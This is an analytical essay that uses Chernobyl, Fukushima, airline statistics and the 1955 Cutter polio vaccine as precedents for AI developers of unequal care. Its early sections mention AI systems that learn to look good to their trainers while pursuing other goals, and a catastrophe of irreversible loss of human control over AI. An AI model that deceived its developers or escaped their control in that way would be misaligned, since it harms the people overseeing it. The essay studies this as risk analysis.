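# Accidents at less careful operators in nuclear power, aviation and medicine manufacturing as a precedent for AI

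## The question and how to measure it

If some developers of powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems are careful and others are not, will the worst failures come from those who are not? The history of nuclear power, commercial aviation and medicine manufacturing bears on this question. In each of these hazardous industries, many organisations use much the same technology but take very unequal care over it. Each industry also has decades of accidents, public inquiries, statistics and repeated attempts to bring the worst performers up to the level of the best.

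Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers intend. It can fail because developers train systems largely by rewarding behaviour that looks good to them, so a system can learn to look good while pursuing something else. Researchers may find methods that prevent this, and *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* includes a hopeful scenario in which safety takes only some "relatively cheap bells and whistles" in the training procedure and a few extra tests. Even then, a developer might not add them because it lacks the skill or the money, or because it doesn't want to lose months to a competitor. In a debate the essay imagines inside an AI company, one speaker rejects repeated proposals for caution, partly because a less cautious company would go ahead anyway. Believing that the danger lies with others can therefore give even a fairly careful developer a reason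 to hurry.

### Three claims

An operator is the organisation that runs the hazardous activity, such as a reactor owner, an airline, a drug manufacturer or an AI developer. Someone who cites nuclear power, aviation or medicine manufacturing as a precedent for AI may be making any of three claims. The rate claim is that less careful operators have more accidents per unit of activity. The share claim is that they cause most of the total harm. The timing claim is that the standards of the most careful operators do not reach the others soon enough to prevent disaster.

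The rate, share and timing claims need different evidence. Accident rates, such as fatal accidents per million flights, settle the rate claim. The share claim also needs exposure, the amount of activity each operator carries out, because rate times exposure gives an operator's expected number of accidents. The timing claim mainly needs a history of which operators adopted which practices and when. A traveller choosing an airline needs only the rate, but a regulator dividing a budget across an industry also needs the share, and can badly misjudge it by inferring it from the rate.

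### Rate, exposure and share

In a hypothetical year, airlines make 10 million flights. Careful airlines make 9 million of them and have 1 fatal accident per 10 million flights. Less careful airlines make the other 1 million and have 36 per 10 million. The expected number of fatal accidents is therefore 0.9 for careful airlines and 3.6 for less careful ones. In this example, less careful airlines have both a higher accident rate and most of the expected accidents, with 80% of the accidents on 10% of the flights.

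If the rates stay the same but the less careful airlines fly only 1% of the 10 million flights, their expected accidents drop to 0.36, against 0.99 for everyone else. Their share of accidents falls to about 27%, so the share claim is now false. The rate claim still holds, because each of their flights remains 36 times as dangerous as a careful airline's.

If less careful operators carry out a fraction *s* of the activity and have *r* times the accident rate of careful ones, their share of expected accidents is *rs* / (*rs* + 1 − *s*). They account for more than half when *s* is greater than 1 / (1 + *r*). This threshold is 2.7% of flights if the accident rates differ 36-fold, and nearly 17% if they differ fivefold. Epidemiologists know the same pattern from Down's syndrome, where older mothers run a much higher risk of having an affected child, but younger mothers have a large share of the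 affected births because there are so many more of them.

The calculation treats every accident as equally bad, which is acceptable for airliners of similar size but much less so for reactors. It also needs a unit of exposure. Flights are easy to count, but the right unit for AI is not obvious. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on how fast AI development should go, offers a starting point with its claim that every extra month of use gives a system more opportunities to do something its developers did not want. If we measure exposure by use, a reckless developer with hardly any users may have a very high accident rate but cause only a small share of all accidents. But the paper also assumes that the danger rises with capability, so an hour of using one system may not carry the same risk as an hour of using another.

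### The chance of at least one disaster

Accident counts are a suitable measure for an industry that keeps operating after each accident. The catastrophe in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, which could happen only once. The relevant measure is therefore the chance that at least one operator has a disaster.

If operator 1 has a yearly probability *p*₁ of disaster, it gets through the year safely with probability 1 − *p*₁. Multiplying these figures gives the chance that every operator gets through, and subtracting the product from one gives the chance that at least one does not:

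1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

Suppose an industry has five operators. Three careful ones each have a 0.1% chance of a disaster per year, and two less careful ones each have a 5% chance. The chance of at least one disaster is then 10.0% a year. Eliminating the risk at the three careful operators would lower it to 9.75%, while halving the risk at the other two would lower it to 5.2%. Over ten years at constant risk, the chance of at least one disaster is 65%. Eliminating the risk at the careful three would lower that to 64%, and halving it at the other two would lower it to about 42%.

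This is the best arithmetic case for worrying about the less careful, and it depends almost entirely on the 0.1%. Suppose the careful operators are merely better than the others, at 3% a year:

| | Careful three at 0.1% | Careful three at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 10.0% | 17.6% |
| Careful three made perfect | 9.75% | 9.75% |
| Risk halved at the other two | 5.2% | 13.2% |

If the risk at careful operators is 3%, working on them does more good than halving the risk at the two less careful operators, even though the less careful ones are still more dangerous. The best choice therefore depends heavily on whether "careful" means safe or only safer than the others. For AI, nobody can look up this risk in a record. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* acknowledges that researchers have not measured how much hazard a given amount of safety research removes.

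The same paper uses hazard rates, which make each operator's share of the risk easier to see. The hazard rate is the monthly risk that the catastrophe strikes, given that it hasn't happened yet. Hazard accumulates over time, and a cumulative hazard *H* gives a probability of 1 − e^(−*H*), so a hazard of 0.12 over a year means a probability of about 11%. Hazards from independent operators add. In the five-operator example they total 0.106 a year, with 97% coming from the two less careful operators. At the pessimistic end, the paper uses a worked example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, with a 75% chance of catastrophe over a period of full-speed AI takeoff. That corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39. Applying a figure like that to the leading developers would be inconsistent with putting their risk at 0.1% a year.

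This multiplication assumes that operators are independent, meaning that a disaster at one makes a disaster at another no more or less likely. The assumption fails when operators share a design. The reactors that melted down at Fukushima in Japan in 2011 were of an American type, the General Electric Mark-1. Downer (2013) notes in *Disowning Fukushima* that 23 plants in the United States still used it and that Switzerland, Spain, the Netherlands, Italy and India had built it too. Regulators in all those countries had approved the design, so they may well have shared some mistaken assumptions.

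Suppose a flaw in a common design has a 2% chance each year of wrecking all five operators at once, however well they run their plants. The total risk goes from 10.0% to 11.8%, which is no great change. The comparison between operators changes far more. A careful operator's yearly risk is now 2.1% and a less careful one's 6.9%, so a fiftyfold gap has shrunk to about threefold. Halving the less careful pair's own risk brings the total down to 7.1%, and no amount of good practice by individual operators gets it below 2%. (A shared design could also just concentrate existing risk in the same bad years. At the limit the chance of at least one disaster then falls to 5%, the risk at the worst operator, but several operators fail together.)

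Comparing operators' accident records cannot reveal a danger that all the operators share. Similarly, if everyone in a country smoked twenty cigarettes a day, a study of who got lung cancer would find only differences in susceptibility and miss the effect of tobacco.

Problems can also spread from one reactor or developer to another. Fallout from the first explosion at Fukushima, a site with six reactors, made the area around the neighbouring units deadly and defeated efforts to contain the accident. The closest equivalent in AI may be theft. *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* raises the possibility that an incautious group steals a system from a developer that would otherwise have handled it carefully. Any accident the system then caused would count towards the incautious group's accident rate, even though a careful developer built it.

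### Sorting operators before the accident

The examples so far assumed that we already knew which operators were careful. In practice someone has to classify them, and the easy way is to wait for an accident, investigate the operator that had it, and find carelessness. This is circular labelling. Careless operators then have all the accidents by definition, so we learn nothing from finding that they do. In the airline example where less careful airlines operate 1% of flights, careful airlines can expect 73% of the accidents, so an observer who used this method would wrongly label the operator careless after nearly three in four accidents.

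People tend to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when they believe they shouldn't. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) gave 692 people a story about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition and a bypass operation that kills 8% of those who have it. Either the man or his physician decided to go ahead. Some participants read that the operation succeeded and others that it failed, but the odds and the reasons for operating were the same. Those who read that it failed rated the decision 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations worse, which is a large effect for psychology. Among people who had said that outcomes should not count, the effect was still 0.64 standard deviations, though that estimate is imprecise. Unlike these online participants, who judged a very short story, an accident investigator has training and months of evidence. But the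 investigator also always knows the outcome, and so could be subject to the same bias.

*Can we examine safety culture in accident investigations, or should we?* (Strauch, 2015) suggests that professional investigators have a version of this problem. Safety culture is the set of attitudes and habits that determine whether an organisation puts safety before output. Strauch, who worked at the US National Transportation Safety Board, quotes a journal editorial's complaint that investigators find it convenient to sum up their findings as an inadequate safety culture at the organisation.

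Industries have their own reasons to label an operator careless only after it has had an accident. Downer describes how nuclear experts protected the credibility of their risk calculations after Fukushima. Some used what Downer calls the relevance defence, arguing that the failed operator was unrepresentative. Officials had done the same after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, calling it "a Soviet accident, not a nuclear accident". Others used the compliance defence, arguing that the calculations were sound and people broke the rules. Yet Japan had a first-class reputation for managing complex engineering until the accident, and it was only afterwards that a report to its parliament traced the causes to ingrained conventions of Japanese culture.

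Downer answers the compliance defence by arguing that rule-breaking turns up wherever anyone looks. After Fukushima drew attention to the industry, reporters found malpractice at nuclear plants around the world. Finding broken rules at the failed operator therefore proves little until someone has searched just as hard at operators that had no accident. Downer is criticising the risk calculations, and his argument is compatible with some operators breaking far more rules than others.

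The remedy is to rank operators by safety practices that outsiders could observe before any accident, and to keep that ranking after an accident happens. Only then can a claim about "careful" and "less careful" operators be tested. Such a ranking is hard to get. The obvious tool is a staff survey, and in two cases researchers have had a survey from before an accident. Antonsen, in *Assessing Safety Culture*, compared a 2003 survey on Snorre Alpha, a Norwegian oil and gas installation, with two investigations of a gas blowout there in 2004. According to Strauch's account of this work, the survey missed problems that came to light after the accident. Staff had believed that they followed procedures and reported incidents much more faithfully than they did.

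*'Ladder'-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes* (Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker, 2022) describes the other case. The researchers surveyed a Dutch air force helicopter squadron in 2013. A few weeks later, one of its helicopters struck a light post with its rotor blades while taxiing. The survey had rated the squadron very mature in how it balanced safety against the mission and how it handled rule-breaking. The accident inquiry, in which the researchers had no part, identified those same traits as causes.

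One squadron, 31 respondents and one rotor strike are weak evidence for "inversely predict". The inquiry may also explain part of the mismatch. Respondents described a squadron that trusted its crews to break rules for the sake of safety, and people can see that habit as good judgement until something goes wrong, then call it indiscipline. The survey did pick up some of the problem, since 32% of respondents chose a description in which crews also broke rules for operational advantage.

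Surveys do better across many operators. Strauch cites a study of US nuclear plants in which sites with better survey results tended to have fewer unplanned reactor shutdowns and better inspection findings, and another that found similar correlations among ocean-going ships. An informative but weak ranking should produce roughly this pattern. A claim about rates concerns averages, so a single accident cannot confirm or refute it, whether the operator was rated highly or poorly. However, both studies relied largely on events common enough to count, and it is much less certain that the same rankings hold for disasters.

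### Lagging in safety and lagging in capability

"Laggard" has two meanings that are easy to confuse in AI. A safety laggard is an operator whose safety practice is behind the best in its industry. A developer can also lag in capability, which means its technology is less powerful than that of the capability leader. An operator can lag in safety without lagging in capability. An airline with poor maintenance can fly the same model of aircraft as one with excellent maintenance, and an AI developer with the strongest system in the world can be behind a smaller rival in safety.

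The hope that careful AI developers will protect everyone else often depends on one developer being both careful and successful. *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* describes a hypothetical company, months ahead of its competitors, that puts its money, best people and own AI systems into safety research, then publishes the resulting methods for everyone to use. The essay concedes that being careful and being successful are "two arguably contradictory properties", because most of what such a company would do for safety is not what it would do to protect its lead.

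The distinction between lagging in safety and lagging in capability matters most for the timing claim. If safety laggards are also well behind in capability, careful developers have time to find the dangers, work out what helps and share it before the laggards have anything comparably dangerous. But if a safety laggard leads in capability, it reaches dangerous capabilities first, when there are the fewest proven safety methods to copy.

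The head start that careful operators need depends on how quickly good practice spreads. In the earlier example, two less careful operators each have a 5% chance of a disaster a year. Suppose that adopting the best available practice would remove this risk completely. If they take one year to adopt it, the chance of a disaster at one or both in the meantime is 9.75%. If they take five years, it is 40%.

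## The Chernobyl investigation

On 26 April 1986 the fourth reactor at the Chernobyl power station, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at the end of a test. It was the worst accident in the history of nuclear power. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), wrote the first international report on it that year. The report was based on a Soviet account that blamed the staff, and it pointed to a badly run plant. INSAG later revised its opinion. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7, put much more weight on the reactor's design and on the organisations responsible for it.

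### How the reactor could run away

A reactor runs on a chain reaction. A uranium atom splits, giving off heat and two or three neutrons, and some of those neutrons split other atoms. Power holds steady when each split causes, on average, exactly one more. Engineers measure any departure from this balance as reactivity. Power rises when reactivity is positive and falls when it is negative. Operators lower reactivity by pushing neutron-absorbing control rods into the core, which holds the fuel, and raise it by pulling them out.

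People can control the chain reaction only because a small fraction of the neutrons, written β, appear seconds late. While reactivity stays below β, the reaction cannot grow without these late neutrons, so power rises slowly enough for motors and operators to respond. Above β, the reaction can grow without them, and power can multiply many times within a second or so.

Chernobyl's reactors were RBMKs, a Soviet design. An RBMK's core is a stack of graphite 7 metres high and nearly 12 metres across, with about 1,700 fuel tubes running through it. Water flows up the tubes and boils, and the steam drives the turbines. The graphite slows the neutrons, which makes them more likely to split uranium. The water carries away heat but also absorbs some neutrons.

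When some of the cooling water in a reactor like Chernobyl's turns to steam, less water is left to absorb neutrons, but the graphite still slows them. More neutrons reach the fuel, power rises, and the extra heat makes more steam. Engineers call steam bubbles voids, and a reactor that behaves this way has a positive void coefficient. Most Western reactors use the water itself to slow neutrons, so boiling tends to weaken their chain reaction.

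The strength of this feedback depended on the other neutron absorbers in the core. Operators started a new RBMK with extra absorbers fixed in some of its tubes, and removed them as the fuel burned up. INSAG-7 reprints a 1991 report by a Soviet commission under Nikolai Steinberg, a former chief engineer at Chernobyl, which gives measurements from the station's first reactor. The void effect was −0.16β with 215 extra absorbers, so steam slightly lowered the power, but +4.9β with 39 left, far too much to control if the reactor lost its water. The commission attributed this large positive effect to the designers' wish to get more energy out of each load of fuel. The designers had calculated that a reactor losing its water would gain at most 2β and then shut itself down.

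Hotter fuel counteracts the effect of the steam, because it captures more neutrons without splitting. This braking effect was the stronger of the two at high power, but at low power a small increase in power produced a much larger volume of steam, and the steam's effect became stronger. An RBMK was therefore most dangerous at low power, and the commission found no analysis of that condition in the design documents.

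The reactor also depended on keeping some of its 211 control rods in the core. Operators tracked this reserve as the operating reactivity margin, which was roughly the amount of absorption still inserted, counted in rods. Below 26 rods they needed the chief engineer's permission to continue, and below 15 they had to shut the reactor down. They understood that these limits kept enough rods available to even out the power across a very large core. Nobody had told them that an emergency shutdown also depended on this reserve to work.

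In an emergency shutdown, the control rods moved down into the core together. Each rod had an absorbing section with 4.5 metres of graphite hanging below it. While the rod was up, the graphite kept out water that would have absorbed neutrons needed for the reaction. But the graphite was shorter than the core, so 1.25 metres of water remained beneath it when the rod was fully raised. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed this water out. Graphite absorbs hardly any neutrons, so for a few seconds the rod raised the power near the bottom of the core instead of lowering it.

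A single rod adding reactivity as it entered the core made little difference, but if nearly all the rods were fully raised, they did so together. The rods took 18 seconds to insert fully. The commission cites calculations that a shutdown with a reserve of 30 rods cut reactivity strongly. With a reserve of 15 rods, it cut reactivity by less than β, the delayed neutron fraction, in the first six seconds, and with 7 rods it increased reactivity for the first eight seconds.

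### The night of 25–26 April 1986

The test was meant to show whether a turbine could power cooling pumps if the station lost its outside electricity supply. The emergency diesel generators would take some time to start, and the designers proposed to use the turbine in the meantime, because it keeps spinning for a while after its steam stops. The station had put reactor 4 into service in December 1983 without checking that this worked, and tests from 1982 onwards had given poor results. The reactor was due to shut down for maintenance, so the staff planned to repeat the test as they reduced its power.

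Operators began to lower the power at 01:06 on 25 April and reached half power before four in the morning. Lowering a reactor's power has an awkward after-effect. Xenon, a gas that forms from the products of fission, absorbs neutrons very strongly, and for some hours after a reduction it builds up faster than the weakened reaction can destroy it. To hold the power up, operators have to pull rods out. At 07:10 the computer put the reserve at 13.2 rods, below the limit for a compulsory shutdown, and the staff carried on. (The computer had left out 12 automatic rods, so the true figure may have been higher.)

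At 14:00 the staff disconnected the emergency cooling system, as the test programme required. At the same hour the grid controller in Kiev asked them to postpone the test, and the reactor kept running at half power without emergency cooling until 23:10. By then the xenon had passed its peak and the reserve was back at 26 rods.

Shortly after midnight the reactor was producing 720 megawatts (MW) of heat, close to the 700 MW planned for the test. At 00:28, as the operator switched from one automatic control system to another, the power fell to about 30 MW. INSAG's 1986 report called this an operator's error, but the commission could not determine why it happened. Xenon was building up again, so the operator had to pull out still more rods to restore power, and the reactor reached only 200 MW. The staff decided to run the test at that level.

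By 01:07 the operators had all eight main pumps running instead of the usual six. With so much water flowing and so little heat, the core contained almost no steam, and the water entering it was about 3°C below boiling. A small rise in power could therefore produce a lot more steam.

At 01:22:30 the computer saved the reactor's state on magnetic tape. After the accident, engineers processed the tape at another power station and found that the reserve had been 8 rods. Nobody in the control room had this figure at the time. The equipment that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to work through its measurements.

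The test began at 01:23:04, when the operators shut off steam to the turbine, and four of the pumps slowed down with it. For about half a minute the automatic controls held the power steady. At 01:23:40 the operator pressed the emergency shutdown button and the rods started down. Three seconds later the instruments showed power rising very fast, to more than 530 MW. In the commission's reconstruction, fuel near the bottom of the core then burst and broke the tubes around it. Three or four broken tubes were enough to shift the massive plate above the core, and the rods jammed about half-way in. Water flashed to steam throughout the core, adding the full void effect. The operator's log for 01:24 records severe shocks and rods that had stopped before reaching the bottom.

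Why the operator pressed the button has been disputed. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who had drawn up the test programme, was in the room. In Nuclear Engineering International in 1991, he described a quiet control room and a routine order to shut down at the end of the test. The records fit his account, since they show no alarm before the operator pressed the button. The reactor's design institute calculated that the rods alone would not have burst the fuel, and suggested further causes such as failing pumps. The commission replied that in four years nobody had published proof of any such cause. INSAG-7 does not settle what triggered the accident but says the rods were probably decisive.

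### Who knew about the faults

A precursor is an earlier, smaller event that shows the same fault as a later disaster. The RBMK had one on 30 November 1975, when an accident at Leningrad 1, the first reactor of the series, released radioactivity. Its operators had also let the reserve fall well below 15 rods. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in one fuel tube.

The secretive Ministry of Medium Machine Building ran the Soviet nuclear weapons programme and was responsible for the RBMK's design. In May 1976 one of its commissions concluded that steam could add reactivity faster than the existing shutdown system could remove it. Chornobyl NPP's *Reasons and scale of the accident* notes that the commission had identified the main causes of the 1986 disaster ten years earlier. According to Dyatlov, the limits of 26 and 15 rods were added to the rules after the Leningrad accident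 without the reason for them, and the staff at Chernobyl never learned what had really happened at Leningrad.

Engineers discovered the fault in the rods at the end of 1983, when experiments during the start-up of a new RBMK at Ignalina, in Lithuania, showed that a shutdown could briefly add reactivity. Start-up tests on Chernobyl 4 showed the same thing. The Kurchatov Institute, which supervised the RBMK's science, warned that a shutdown from half power might increase reactivity and that closer analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. The chief designer told every RBMK station that he would correct the design and that, until then, no more than 150 rods should be fully raised. He did not correct the design, and the limit was never added to the operating instructions. The limit would have given little protection anyway. The commission calculated that it allowed a reserve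 as low as 3 to 5 rods. INSAG-7 suggests that people believed the dangerous conditions would never arise.

The stations had some warning of the problem. Chornobyl NPP acknowledges that the managers of all RBMK stations knew of the Ignalina result, although the control room staff did not. Dyatlov also recalled, in a second article for Nuclear Engineering International in 1995, that alarms for excess power had sometimes sounded just after an emergency shutdown. Staff dismissed them as spurious because nobody could explain them. An analysis quoted by the commission criticises the Ministry of Power, which ran the stations, for not demanding an investigation of such signals.

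Steinberg, interviewed by Nuclear Engineering International, attributed the designers' inaction to economics. He said the Soviet Union wanted nuclear electricity so it could export its oil and gas, but could not make enough of the heavy steel vessels that its other main reactor type required. Its factories could easily supply the parts for the RBMK. *The Accident and the Safety of RBMK-Reactors* (1996), by the German reactor safety organisation GRS, similarly says that planners chose the RBMK because they wanted to build many large reactors quickly from components that industry already knew how to make.

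An independent regulator might have objected to the design, because it broke the Soviet Union's own safety rules. Those rules called for an emergency system that would stop the chain reaction quickly and reliably at the press of a button. But the State Committee for the Supervision of Nuclear Power Safety, one of the bodies that approved the plant's safety report, was until 1984 a division of the ministry responsible for the reactor's design.

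### INSAG's two reports

In August 1986 Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna that the cause of the accident was an "extremely improbable combination" of rule violations by the staff. They did not mention the fault in the rods, although the Kurchatov Institute had already examined 13 possible explanations that year and found that only the effect of the rods fitted the recorded data. Steinberg says that the Soviet leadership had stressed the designers' errors in June, and he can only assume that the ministry then persuaded the government to protect the industry's reputation.

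INSAG found the Soviet account plausible and did not try to construct others. Outside analysts, working from the data released in Vienna, had trouble reproducing the surge and began to suspect the rods. Soviet experts acknowledged the fault in 1987. By 1992 several of the original charges had fallen apart:

| Charge against the staff in 1986 | Finding in INSAG-7 |
|---|---|
| They ran the reactor below 700 MW, which the rules forbade | No such rule existed before the accident |
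| They switched off the emergency cooling | The chief engineer could allow it and did. It had no effect on the accident, but leaving it off for 11 hours was poor practice |
| They blocked a shutdown signal linked to the turbines | Normal procedures required this at low power, and the signal would probably not have saved the reactor |
| They ran all eight pumps at once | No document forbade it, though the flow through some pumps was too high |
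| They let the reserve of inserted rods fall too low | True, and more dangerous than INSAG had realised |

INSAG-7 still faults the operators, calling their critical actions "most ill judged". When they could not reach the planned power, they changed the test on the spot, although the reactor was in a very different state from the one they had prepared for. They also raised nearly all the control rods so far that even well-designed rods would have been slow to take effect.

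Dyatlov regarded this as blaming people for a faulty machine. He asked in Nuclear Engineering International how operators should have compensated for design errors they did not know about. He wrote that the rules allowed a power of 200 MW, and that the reactor would still have exploded if the operators had cancelled the test and shut it down. Dyatlov had good reason to resent the official version, since he had received a very large dose of radiation that night and then spent nearly four years in prison.

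But the evidence for much of his case comes from other people. The Steinberg commission described how an RBMK could have reached the same condition without any action by the staff. If the automatic controls cut the power from full to 200–300 MW while the reserve stood at a permitted 26 rods, xenon could bring the reserve below 15 about an hour later. The rules would then have required the operators to shut the reactor down, which might have destroyed it. Chornobyl NPP reports that the chief designer's organisation, which had good reason to prefer a different answer, published results in 1993 showing that an unmodified RBMK at low power could not survive even the type of accident it was supposed to withstand.

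Dyatlov is less convincing when he plays down the low reserve, which was 8 rods when the permitted minimum was 15. By his estimate, the missing seven added only 0.14% of reactivity to a void effect that was already 2.5–3.0%, but this counts only the effect of steam. The commission's figures for the rods show that an emergency shutdown weakly reduces reactivity with a reserve of 15 rods and increases it with a reserve of 7. Breaching the limit therefore mattered, for a reason nobody had explained to the staff.

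INSAG's criticism also doesn't depend on whether the operators knew about the flaw in the control rods. Stopping when a test can no longer go to plan is a sensible rule because it protects people from dangers they have not thought of. At 00:28 the reactor was nearly off, and the operators could have left it that way. Chornobyl NPP now calls restoring power the fatal decision. INSAG is right that this was poor conduct, but it is a much weaker explanation of the explosion, since a similar lapse at a reactor with a working shutdown system would most likely have ended with the reactor switched off.

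### Was Chernobyl a less careful operator?

INSAG introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on Chernobyl and devoted a separate report to the concept in 1991. People now use the concept to compare operators, but it began as part of the explanation of a disaster, which again raises the risk of circular labelling.

A psychological laboratory belonging to the Soviet nuclear ministry had data on Chernobyl's staff from before and after the explosion. The commission summarized the laboratory's studies as showing that the staff were "no better, but no worse" than those at other nuclear plants. The studies covered personality and social psychology, which are only indirect evidence of how people run a reactor. INSAG-7 states that local practices at Soviet plants did not reflect a safety culture and that Chernobyl's "may be assumed" typical, but INSAG did not support that assumption with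 a comparison of stations. Still, Leningrad's operators had let their reserve fall too low eleven years before the explosion. Chernobyl would probably not have stood out in a ranking of Soviet stations in 1985.

Such a ranking also could not have revealed the main danger, because every RBMK had the same faulty rods. The Soviet Union built 17 reactors of this family, including two larger ones at Ignalina, according to *From reactors to shipping* by the Norwegian environmental group Bellona. They are a real case of the shared design flaw in the earlier five-operator example.

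A ranking of countries would have looked different. By the 1970s, plants abroad commonly had a containment, a strong shell that keeps radioactive material in after an accident, but the RBMK had only a partial one. When a reactor at Three Mile Island in the United States partly melted down in 1979, Soviet nuclear leaders announced that such an accident was impossible under socialism and did not act on its lessons. Outsiders could have observed both before 1986. The Soviet Union also spent less than a tenth as much as the United States on establishing that its nuclear plants were safe, but this became known only after the Iron Curtain fell.

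The safety laggard at Chernobyl was therefore a national system that included the designer, the operator and the regulator. INSAG-7 similarly finds a deficient safety culture throughout the Soviet nuclear organisations. On this reading, the worst accident happened where practice was visibly behind, which supports the share claim, though a single accident is little evidence about rates. It is also unclear who counts as the "operator", because one ministry ran the station and another was responsible for the design. Chornobyl NPP complains that no organisation had full responsibility for safety.

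### Refitting the other reactors

The Soviet authorities announced the main improvements to the RBMK less than six weeks after the explosion. The Ministry of Medium Machine Building's commission had called for a faster shutdown system in 1976, so the ten-year delay had little to do with ignorance of what to fix.

Engineers first put extra absorbers back into the cores, 30 in each at first and later 80 or more. Losing the water makes less difference when other materials are absorbing plenty of neutrons. The absorbers also weaken the chain reaction, so operators compensated with richer fuel, in which 2.4% of the uranium was the readily split form instead of 2%. By Dyatlov's figures, these measures reduced the void effect from about +5β to +0.8β. Steam still raised the power, but losing the water no longer added enough reactivity by itself to take the reactor past β.

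New control rods left no column of water beneath them, and the time for full insertion fell from 18 seconds to 12. Engineers also fitted a separate fast system of 24 rods, designed to remove more than 2β of reactivity within 2.5 seconds. Operators had to keep a reserve of 43 to 48 rods and shut the reactor down if the reserve fell to 30, and a control-room display showed the current figure. A new rule prohibited steady operation below 700 MW. The staff were said to have broken this rule in 1986, but it did not exist then.

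INSAG wrote only that it "has been told" of these changes, because it had not inspected them. In 1996 GRS judged that the countries with RBMKs had done a lot but had only partly removed the safety deficiencies, mainly because they lacked money. Steinberg points out that the modern RBMK is described in its documents as able to survive the simultaneous rupture of nine fuel tubes, but that nobody has ever tested this.

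Ten years after the explosion, Ukraine was still operating RBMKs at Chernobyl, next to the ruined reactor. Lithuania has since closed the two at Ignalina for safety reasons. Russia retired two at Leningrad in 2018 and 2020, and Nuclear News' *Unit 1 at Kursk plant is retired* (2021) reports the closure of another after 45 years of producing electricity. In January 2026 Russia still had seven in service and was the only country using the type, according to the trade news service NucNet. In *Russia* (2026), the World Nuclear Association gives licence dates of 2027 for Smolensk 1 and 2030 for Leningrad 3 and 4 and Kursk 4, and expects the last RBMK to close by the mid-2030s.

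## Investigations of contaminated medicines

Medicine manufacturing allows closer comparisons between operators than Chernobyl does, because several firms often make the same product for similar patients at the same time. In April 1955 five American companies supplied a new polio vaccine, all using the same published method. Most of the harm came from one of them, Cutter Laboratories of Berkeley, California.

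### Live virus in the polio vaccine

Polio is a viral infection that can cause permanent paralysis. In 1952, its worst year in the United States, nearly 58,000 people caught it and about 3,000 died. Jonas Salk, a researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, made a vaccine by treating the virus with formaldehyde so that it could no longer cause disease but still prompted the body to make antibodies.

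Formaldehyde takes time to kill the virus. Salk's son Peter, interviewed for Pittwire's *Q&A*, explains that the team measured how much live virus remained at each stage and worked out how long the treatment had to last. Some extra time in formaldehyde would give a wide margin of safety if the virus kept dying off at the predicted rate, but in commercial production it did not always do so. According to Offit (2005), in *Companies, Courts, and the Cutter Case*, Salk realised soon after the disaster that poor filtration had left cell debris in the vaccine that kept formaldehyde from reaching some of the virus.

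Makers also tested the finished vaccine by injecting it into monkeys or adding it to cell cultures, the more sensitive method. But these tests could examine only a sample of the vaccine. If one dose in 1,000 contained live virus, a batch of 100,000 doses would contain about 100 infectious ones, but a laboratory that tested the equivalent of 500 doses would find no live virus 61% of the time.

The fault had already turned up a year earlier, when the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, a charity, was preparing a large field trial. The maker's laboratory, Salk's and the federal government's each tested every lot of trial vaccine. The Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955) records that two of the first six lots failed in the federal laboratory and two more failed the makers' own tests. The organisers postponed the trial for four weeks and went ahead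 after tests found no live virus in ten further batches. To reduce variation, they used vaccine only from the two largest producers, Parke Davis and Eli Lilly. On 12 April 1955 they announced that the vaccine worked, and the government licensed six manufacturers the same day.

The checks for general sale were looser. The Public Health Service released most lots after reading the maker's records, and finished its own cell-culture tests on only about half of them before release. The rules did not require makers to report discarded lots, so a firm that discarded every third lot because it contained live virus could have submitted the same clean records as a firm that never found any. Yet the discarded lots were the best warning that a process was unreliable and that some of the lots that passed might also contain live virus.

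On 26 April officials learned of six cases of polio among children who had received Cutter's vaccine. They asked Cutter to withdraw it the next day, and the company notified its distributors in less than an hour. By late May the Public Health Service had these figures for the first month after vaccination:

| Maker | People vaccinated | Paralytic cases | Paralytic cases per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
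| Cutter | 409,000 | 59 | 14.4 |
| Wyeth | 776,000 | 7 | 0.9 |
| Eli Lilly | 2,514,000 | 10 | 0.4 |
| Parke Davis | 1,234,000 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Pitman-Moore | 461,000 | 0 | 0 |

Cutter had vaccinated under 8% of these people but had 76% of the paralytic cases. Its rate of paralytic cases was 38 times that of the other four makers combined, close to the 36-fold gap in the earlier airline example. The true gap was probably wider, because some vaccinated children would have caught polio anyway. Based on previous years, officials expected 24 polio cases of all kinds among children who received Lilly's vaccine in school clinics, and counted 29. Among those who received Cutter's, they expected 5 and counted 35. Paralysis began in the injected limb in 43 of 55 Cutter cases but only 1 of 10 Lilly cases.

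The virus then spread to unvaccinated people. Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall, in *Surveillance of Poliomyelitis in the United States in 1955*, counted 204 cases linked to Cutter, including 105 in the families of vaccinated people and 20 in the wider community. Three-quarters of the 204 cases were paralytic, and 11 people died. *Disease Detectives Called in to Solve Polio Scare*, a later account from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), puts the total at 260. Offit's figure of 70,000 includes mild infections, most of which no doctor would have recognised as polio.

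### Trouble at other vaccine makers

Two of Cutter's lots, both used in Idaho, caused much of the harm, with about 152 linked cases per 100,000 injections. Most of its other school lots had between 12 and 15 per 100,000, and one lot that went to 34,000 children had no linked cases. One lot of Wyeth's vaccine looks similar to an ordinary Cutter lot, so these differences matter for judging Wyeth.

In May 1955 health officials in Pennsylvania and then Maryland began to report polio linked to lot 236 of Wyeth's vaccine. Langmuir's team analysed the cases that August in *The Wyeth Problem* (1955), a government document marked as not for publication. Maryland had reported only 25 cases of polio in twelve weeks. Six belonged to a small outbreak that began with one child's dose of Cutter vaccine, 15 were linked to lot 236, and the other four had no known connection to a vaccine. The team concluded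 that live virus in the lot was the only possible explanation for the 15 cases.

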